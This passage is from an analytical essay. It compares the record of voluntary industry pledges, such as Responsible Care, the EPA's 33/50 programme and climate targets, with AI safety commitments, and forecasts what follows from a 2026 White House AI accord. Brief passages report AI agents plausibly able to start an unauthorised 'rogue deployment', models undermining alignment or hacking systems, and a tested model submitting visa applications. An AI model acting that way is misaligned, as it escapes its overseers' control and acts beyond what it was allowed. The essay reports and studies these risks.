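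Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That second test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the study, as membership grew only from 130 to 160. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme did not visibly improve its members' emissions than that it made them worse.

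After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved at about their earlier pace, while non-members sped up. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look like a success. Non-members may have sped up because the programme drew public attention to them. If so, it may have done some good that would make it look worse in a comparison with non-members.

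The firms that chose to join were larger, better known and dirtier than others in their line of business. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers some protection, because outsiders could not easily tell them apart from careful members. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would exaggerate how much dirtier they were than other firms.

### The 33/50 programme

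In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They got publicity and certificates, faced no penalty for dropping out, and did not have to set targets of their own. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

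The goal was met, but it is much less clear that the promises were the reason. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, give the cuts that different groups made between 1991 and 1995:

| Group | Cut by those that joined | Cut by those that did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 points |
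| Publicly owned companies in the study | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 points |
| All facilities of participating companies | 52.3% | 39.5% | 12.8 points |
| Facilities in the study | 46.3% | 42.8% | 3.5 points |

An evaluator could find that pledging had an 11-point benefit or a slightly negative effect, depending on which companies they compare. The first row mixes large listed corporations with thousands of other firms, many of which may have been poor matches for those that joined. The listed companies are probably more alike, but Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that their sample may not be representative.

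Their main analysis covers only facilities whose parent companies had joined, and compares 126 that made their own commitment with 1,908 that did not. They chose this design because a company got the publicity even if only one of its facilities took part, so a facility had little to gain by signing up for show. After adjusting for past emissions, government inspections and local conditions, they found that a facility's commitment had no statistically significant effect.

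An earlier study by Bi and Khanna (2009) found that participating facilities did cut their emissions significantly more. Its sample included facilities whose parent companies never joined. Both results could be right. If companies that joined told all their factories to pollute less, the 1,908 comparison facilities would have responded too, and comparing facilities within the same company would miss the promise's effect. Vidovic and Khanna's result is therefore stronger evidence about facilities' commitments than about companies' promises. Regulation could also have caused the cuts, because some of the 17 chemicals were hazardous air pollutants that the government was starting to restrict.

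### Carbon targets

*Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) matched companies that set carbon targets with companies of similar market value in the same industry. Those with targets cut their direct emissions more over the following year. After three years, the effect was very weak and, if anything, slightly in the opposite direction. A company that knows its emissions are about to fall has a good reason to announce a target, so this pattern could appear even if the targets changed nothing.

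Within an industry, companies with lower emissions were more likely to commit, the opposite of what happened with Responsible Care. A carbon target sets a figure that a company may miss, so it appeals more to companies that can reach it cheaply. Chemical firms could join Responsible Care without promising any particular cut. In the 2025 version of *Firm Commitments*, Bolton and Kacperczyk still conclude that the targets had little effect on the total emissions of all companies, including those that made no commitment.

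They also found that companies tended to measure their cuts from a year with unusually high emissions. For example, a company that normally emits 100 tonnes but emitted 110 in its base year can report a 9% cut just by returning to normal. Comparing actual emissions before and after the announcement avoids giving the company credit for this.

*Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) examines longer-term promises. Among 1,972 large companies, the number that had promised net zero rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Using a matched group of 906 firms, the paper compares companies that had made the promise with similar ones that had not yet done so.

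In their data, future pledgers averaged 1.84 on a score for the quality of climate management before they pledged, while the others averaged 1.21. After matching, the averages were 1.75 and 1.73. Emissions then fell somewhat more among the companies that pledged, particularly after two or three years, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The falls were larger among about 200 major emitters, but this group was too small to match in the same way.

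Companies that made net-zero pledges got better at some of the more demanding parts of climate management, especially long-term strategy. The improvement often began the year before the pledge, mostly among companies that pledged in 2021. Dietz and Hastreiter think a net-zero pledge is often the public announcement of a change in strategy already under way. Companies without a pledge were catching up on basic practices, such as disclosing emissions.

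The two studies' results differ partly because they cover different promises. Many of Bolton and Kacperczyk's targets were due within about ten years, while most net-zero targets are for 2050. The matching may also matter, since Dietz and Hastreiter matched firms on past emissions and management quality as well as size. If well-managed companies cut emissions anyway, a study that does not match on management will attribute some of those cuts to the pledge.

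Some researchers are more optimistic. Bauer, Offner and colleagues found that emissions declined after companies made green pledges, usually with the largest effects in high-emission industries. Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, report causal evidence that targets approved by an outside body reduce emissions.

### Outside checks, penalties and the threat of regulation

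The best evidence that outside checking works comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their environmental impact. Independent auditors certify the facilities that meet it. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* covers thousands of American factories and reports that the standard attracted companies with better environmental records, which improved further after adopting it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which had no such checks in the 1990s, attracted more polluting firms and showed no comparable improvement.

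| Programme or promise | Outside checking | Effect on those that joined |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | None required | No sign of faster improvement |
| 33/50 | Emissions reports required by law, but no check on individual promises | Disputed |
| Carbon targets | Outside approval for some targets | Extra cuts after one year, very weak after three |
| Net-zero targets | Varied | Possibly small cuts, not distinguishable from zero |
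| ISO 14001 | Independent certification | Further improvement |

This pattern suggests that outside checking helps but does not prove it, because the programmes also differed in many other ways. Certification does not always work. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* identified 37 studies of schemes that certify goods and services. Only 14 of the studies used credible methods, and six of those found benefits.

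What the outsiders check also matters. SBTi approves a company's target before the company has met it, so approval can rule out weak targets but doesn't ensure that companies meet strong ones. Bolton and Kacperczyk's 2021 draft is inconsistent on whether SBTi's stricter criteria helped. In the introduction, they describe a stronger effect for targets reported to CDP, which had looser criteria, but they later conclude that SBTi's requirements had "more bite".

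The effect of penalties is harder to test because few of these programmes used any. King and Lenox point to the American nuclear industry, whose own safety body twice passed its findings about a member to the federal regulator. In one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits this system with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But the industry had few companies and limited competition, and Rees's account is a case study without a comparison group. It would be hard to separate the effect of penalties from that of a regulator that could close a plant.

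The effect of threatened regulation is especially hard to study by comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members. If companies fear a law that would cover the whole industry, non-members have the same reason to improve, so the two groups could look alike even if the threat worked very well. Still, the threat was not enough to make Responsible Care's members improve faster than non-members, even though the trade association had long aimed to avoid government intervention.

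King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes assess compliance impartially and use campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He added that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with helping to improve Responsible Care. By 2002 the industry had introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

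### What a study of AI promises would need

The main evaluations of AI safety promises do not compare how signatories and non-signatories changed after the promises were made. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index includes two companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments, but its grades do not measure how each company changed afterward.

A better study would compare companies that signed with similar companies that did not, and would measure both groups before the promise as well as after it. For the White House commitments, archived documents could provide some of the earlier measurements, such as how often each company published a safety report with a major model before July 2023.

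Comparison companies would be hard to find because most leading American developers signed. Researchers could compare early signatories with companies that had not yet signed, as Dietz and Hastreiter did. Apple signed the White House commitments a year after the first group, but the companies that signed in September 2023 could serve as a comparison for less than two months. Four companies joined the Seoul commitments almost nine months after the first signatories, although one of them, Magic, had probably published a safety framework before joining.

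With so few companies, the study could detect only a large effect. Suppose researchers compared sixteen signatories with eight other companies, and every company had a 50% chance of testing its models for some danger whether it had signed or not. The approximate margin of error for the difference between the groups would be:

1.96 × √(0.25/16 + 0.25/8) ≈ 0.42

Luck alone could easily produce a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points. Counting model releases instead of companies would add less data than it appears to, because a company tends to handle its releases similarly.

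Researchers would also need evidence that does not depend on what companies choose to publish. Otherwise, a company that first described its existing tests after signing would seem to have just started testing. King and Lenox could avoid much of this problem because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. The documents that California's SB 53 now requires come too late to evaluate the promises of 2023, but they could provide a baseline for later ones.

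It would be easier to test whether outside checking helps. If sixteen companies each made eight promises, auditors could choose half of the 128 at random, tell the companies which ones they would check, and assess all of them a year later. Random selection would prevent companies from choosing only the promises they expected to keep. Companies might still move staff from the unchecked promises to the checked ones, which would make the audits look more effective than they were.

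## Forecasting responses to future promises and warnings

About six in ten of the companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul published them, and about six in ten companies with climate targets for 2020 reported meeting them. The average score on the White House promises was 53%. These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that institutions keep their promises a bit more than half the time.

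### Comparing the AI and climate rates

| | White House promises | Seoul safety frameworks | Climate targets for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Parts of promises | Companies | Companies with numerical targets |
| Result | 256 of 480 points | 12 of 20 | 633 of 1,041 |
| Rate | 53% | 60% | 61% |
| Who judged success | Outside researchers | Outside researchers | The companies |
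| Rate with silence left out | About 67% | 60% | 88% |

The rate of kept promises depends heavily on whether one counts companies or individual items. No company got all thirty points for its White House promises, so a rule that fails a company for any missing item would give a rate of zero out of sixteen. Jiang and colleagues used a somewhat similar rule for companies with several climate targets, but a climate target is a number that a company can plan for, while many of the White House promises were vague.

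Silence also needs to be counted the same way in each column. Saying nothing about the security of model weights is like letting a climate target disappear without comment, while Anthropic's rewriting of its pause pledge is more like publicly replacing a target. If a company promised a framework at Seoul and didn't publish one, that counts as a failure.

Wang and colleagues did not publish a total for silence, but it accounted for 14 of Apple's 26 zeros. If the same split held for all 184 zeros outside the public reporting commitment:

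184 × 14/26 ≈ 99 silent zeros

256 / (480 − 99) ≈ 67%

Apple had the lowest score, so its split may not be typical. The climate rate is higher whether silence counts as failure (61% against 53%) or is excluded (88% against 67%). Some of that gap is probably due to the climate companies reporting their own success.

### A procedure for making a forecast

A forecaster first has to write a question that two people would answer the same way afterwards. "Will AI companies accept outside scrutiny?" is too vague because it lacks a date, a list of companies, a test that someone can apply using public documents, and a rule for how to count a company that says nothing.

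The next step is to choose a reference class of similar past promises. The Seoul frameworks are a natural choice for a promise to publish a document, but a promise to spend money or give up revenue needs a different class, such as climate targets in high-emission industries.

Twelve of twenty is 60%, but twenty companies are too few to pin down the underlying rate. One common method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any data come in. In practice this means adding one success and one failure:

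(12 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 13/22 ≈ 59%

If nothing else were known about the next company, the estimate would be 59%. The same method gives a 90% range of roughly 42% to 76% for the true rate.

The companies didn't decide independently, but that range assumes they did. They hire one another's staff, read one another's frameworks and worry about being the only one without a document. If OpenAI publishes and Google follows because OpenAI did, the two decisions provide less information than two unrelated ones. Suppose the twenty companies were ten pairs whose members always did the same thing. That would leave ten independent decisions, six of them successes. The estimate would barely change, to 58%, but the 90% range would widen to 35–80%. With five groups of four, the range would be 27–85%.

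The last step is to adjust for how the new promise differs from the old ones.

| Feature of the promise | Effect on the chance of follow-through | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lower if keeping it is expensive | Targets disappeared more often in the energy sector |
| Precision | Lower if the test is exact | Twelve companies published frameworks, but only six included all three central elements |
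| Outside checking | Higher | Factories with ISO 14001 certification improved further |
| Legal force | Higher for the legal minimum, perhaps lower for anything beyond it | Anthropic wrote a thinner framework for California than its own policy |
| Dependence on rivals | Lower if rivals can gain by ignoring it | Four companies weakened or dropped pause pledges |

Adjustments are easier in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 59% is odds of about 1.44. If keeping a promise would take much more money or effort than publishing a framework, a forecaster might halve the odds to 0.72, which is a probability of 42%. Doubling the odds instead would give a probability of 74%.

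Nobody has measured how large these adjustments should be, so halving or doubling the odds is a judgement. The features also overlap. A pause is expensive largely because rivals might not pause, so a forecaster who lowers the odds once for cost and again for rivals may be counting the same problem twice.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a good test for this procedure because most of it hasn't come due. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

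- Each company runs internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
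- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

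The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same day, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

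Two companies acted before there were any deadlines. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR published its first assessment under this arrangement on 5 November, 37 days after the signing, but it covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than whether Anthropic's safety controls work.

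OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

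On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same employee-level access that Anthropic was offering. Seventeen days later, OpenAI made a weaker promise in the accord. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot looked much more restrictive than what Altman had pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the pilot plausibly satisfied the accord but not Altman's pledge, and was bothered that OpenAI mentioned only the accord.

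### Will most of the companies publish an audit?

The question is whether, by 29 September 2027, the public will be able to read outside evaluations of at least four of the six companies, each with findings on whether at least one of the company's safety controls works. The evaluators must have done the work after the accord was signed. Redactions are acceptable if the report discloses them. A press release saying that an audit took place is not enough.

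The accord does not require any of this. An auditor can report privately to the board, and a company can keep all four points without publishing anything. There is a recent precedent for work staying private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish its rules for advanced models after officials met AI companies at the White House in August.

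The Seoul base rate of 59% is a reasonable starting point. The safety frameworks that all six companies have published don't justify a higher figure, because a company writes its own framework, while an auditor may find something embarrassing and an audit can expose commercial secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* relays a Reuters report that both companies negotiated for control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

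The companies' situations are too different for one rate to fit all six. The estimates below are judgements.

| Company | Chance of a qualifying report | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 95% | METR already has access and is due to publish |
| OpenAI | 85% | Its evaluators expect to publish findings |
| Google | 35% | It took part in an earlier METR assessment |
| Meta | 30% | It also took part, but has a weaker record on frameworks |
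| xAI | 20% | It published its framework late and released Grok 4 without a safety report |
| Nvidia | 15% | Its framework has no capability thresholds for an auditor to check |

To get the chance of at least four reports, one adds up the chances of every combination with four or more. The likeliest is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish while xAI and Nvidia do not:

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.35 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 6%

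All the qualifying combinations together come to about 22%, if the companies decide independently.

One event could settle the question for four companies at once. In early 2026 METR studied the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it had access to the companies' most capable internal models. It concluded that their agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR called that exercise a pilot, so a second edition is quite likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all four companies take part again in time, and a 50% chance that the report then contains a finding about each company's own controls:

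0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.22 ≈ 41%

The forecast is about 40%, and anything from 25% to 60% seems defensible. Small changes to the test would move the forecast well outside that range. The chance that at least four companies announce an auditor by the end of 2026 is perhaps 85%, because hiring one costs little, the date is close and two companies have more or less done so already. The chance that four companies publish an audit of all their controls, without having the right to cut the text, is probably below 10%.

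A forecaster should revise the 40% estimate in January. If two or more companies have missed the hiring deadline, 25% would be more sensible. If Google and Meta have hired evaluators with a written right to publish, the estimate should rise to about 65%.

Even a clear "yes" would be weak evidence that the accord changed what the companies did. Four of the six had given METR access months before they signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators earlier in September. The accord could matter more for xAI and Nvidia, which had made no such arrangement with METR.

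Publication may not change what the companies do, either. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted common measurement standards and a duty to fix what the testers find. The accord does call for companies to fix problems, but their own boards decide whether they have done so.

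### How often disasters and warnings change policy

Forecasts about governments need a different reference class. Research suggests that a severe accident is less likely to force politicians to act than many people assume.

The broadest study is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (2021), in which Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues compared 85 countries over eight years. Countries that suffered more frequent or more severe disasters were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. The comparison with AI incidents is imperfect because natural hazards such as earthquakes can't be regulated and aren't a company's fault.

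*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that a mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the American state where it happened over the following year. Republican legislatures passed 75% more laws loosening gun restrictions after a mass shooting, while there was no significant effect on laws where Democrats controlled the legislature. An incident can therefore lead to many bills without producing the law that the people most alarmed by it want.

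In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a disaster influenced Congress more when an organised community of experts already had proposals to promote. This fits the view that open letters supply ideas officials can use later.

How often officials act on a warning depends heavily on who gives it. US agencies carry out roughly three quarters of the recommendations of the Government Accountability Office, which audits them for Congress, within four years. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, puts its own long-run success rate above 80%. No major open letter on AI has had its main request met in full. The two official bodies make narrower requests, usually of an organisation that has the power to act on them and often has to reply in writing. Their rates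 are therefore a poor guide to how officials will respond to the next open letter.

### Would a new serious incident bring a binding law?

"National law" here means a federal law in the United States, where all six signatories are based. The country matters because it is much more likely that some country will pass a law than that a particular one will. If an AI system causes at least one death or $100 million of damage, will a federal law imposing enforceable safety duties on developers of advanced AI be signed within twelve months? Executive orders, export controls and voluntary accords do not count.

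There is no good set of AI cases yet, so the table uses ten well-known disasters and scandals from other fields. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026, and the twelve-month period after that has not ended.

| Event | Federal law that followed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 8 |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | 22 |
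| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 2 |
| Enron bankruptcy, 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 |
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | No major drilling safety law | None |
| Second Boeing 737 MAX crash, 2019 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act | 21 |
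| Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, 2021 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | 10 |
| East Palestine train derailment, 2023 | No major rail safety law | None |

Congress acted within a year in four of the ten cases and within two years in eight, so the forecast depends heavily on the question's twelve-month limit. Laws can also take time to put into effect. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, Congress told an agency to write the detailed reporting rules, and companies waited years for them.

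With the uniform prior, four out of ten gives an estimate of 5/12, or 42%, with a 90% range of 20% to 65%. That is too high as a starting point because famous cases are a poor sample. Halving the odds seems a fair correction.

The political situation justifies halving the odds again. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing, praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

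Some things point the other way. Legislators already have three detailed proposals, which is the condition Birkland thought important, although a new Congress starts in January 2027 and they will have to introduce their bills again. OpenAI is backing one of them, the FRONTIER Act, as Rubio-Licht notes. Even the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Raising the odds by half for all this gives:

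5/7 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1.5 ≈ 0.27

0.27 / 1.27 ≈ 21%

The forecast is therefore about 20%. Someone who gave the president's opposition more weight could reasonably say 10%, and someone who expected a serious incident to change his mind could say 35%. An attack that killed hundreds of people might raise the chance of a law to 50% or more. Another break-in like July's would not meet the question's definition and would probably leave the chance below 10%.

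This forecast is conditional on such an incident occurring. If the chance of one in the coming year were 30% (an invented figure), the chance of both an incident and a law within twelve months of it would be about 6%.

Some executive action is far more likely, perhaps 90%. Officials have reacted to several AI incidents within days or weeks, and they are now better organised to do so. In October, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the task force's first action, before it had formally adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has since told companies to report incidents. An administration that can act this quickly without Congress may also feel less need for a new law.

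### How earlier forecasts did

Experts have a mixed record at this kind of prediction. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. This result is the main argument for starting a forecast with a base rate, even a rough one.

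Forecasts based on base rates can be badly wrong when the technology is changing. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

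Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade such predictions. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better:

Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

Experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question is too little to judge either group by, but both also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the tournament. Incidents that depend on AI's abilities may therefore happen sooner than forecasters expect, even if legislators act as slowly as before.

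Few forecasts about AI promises have been scored. The forecasting platform Metaculus reviewed its AI questions in 2023 and found that its users had done better than chance, but most such questions are about technology. Hermle and Leicht's forecast about company safety policies included no probability, so it cannot get a Brier score.

The 40% forecast that four companies will have published by 29 September 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.36 if they have and 0.16 if they haven't. The forecast about a new law can be scored only if a serious incident happens.

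### Two objections

One good objection is that 2026 broke the old pattern, so rates from 2024 no longer apply. OpenAI stopped work on one model and shelved another, the government forced a product offline, and outside evaluators began working inside two leading companies. Few people would have predicted all of that from the Seoul frameworks.

But much of the old pattern continued. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same year, Congress passed none of its main proposals on advanced AI, and the accord, like the White House promises of 2023, has no penalties. The forecasts above already include the two biggest changes, which were in the speed of executive action and the companies' willingness to let outsiders in.

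A forecaster who believes in the break can give old cases less weight without throwing them away. Suppose that companies had kept five of six comparable promises since July 2026 (an invented record), and that each Seoul case counts for half as much as a new one:

(6 + 5 + 1) / (10 + 6 + 2) = 12/18 ≈ 67%

The estimate rises from 59% to 67%, a real but modest difference. If the new pattern lasts, the recent cases will soon outweigh the old ones anyway.

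The other objection is that critics keep most of the records, and critics notice failures. This is a serious problem for the evidence behind the adjustments for cost and rivals, much of which comes from individual cases that journalists and watchdogs chose to write about. It matters less for the base rates, because METR listed every company that signed in Seoul, including those that did well, and Jiang and colleagues started from every company in CDP's data that met their criteria. Strict graders could still have marked companies down on the White House promises. But news coverage of climate targets was biased in the companies' favour, so we can't assume that the public record always makes companies look worse than they are.

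The best way to avoid selective scoring is to list the promises before anyone knows the results. The White House statement of 3 December makes this unusually easy because it contains five dated commitments for each of six companies, all due by 31 January 2027. Anyone can copy down these thirty commitments now, decide how to treat a company's silence, and score them all on 1 February, including those that get no press coverage.
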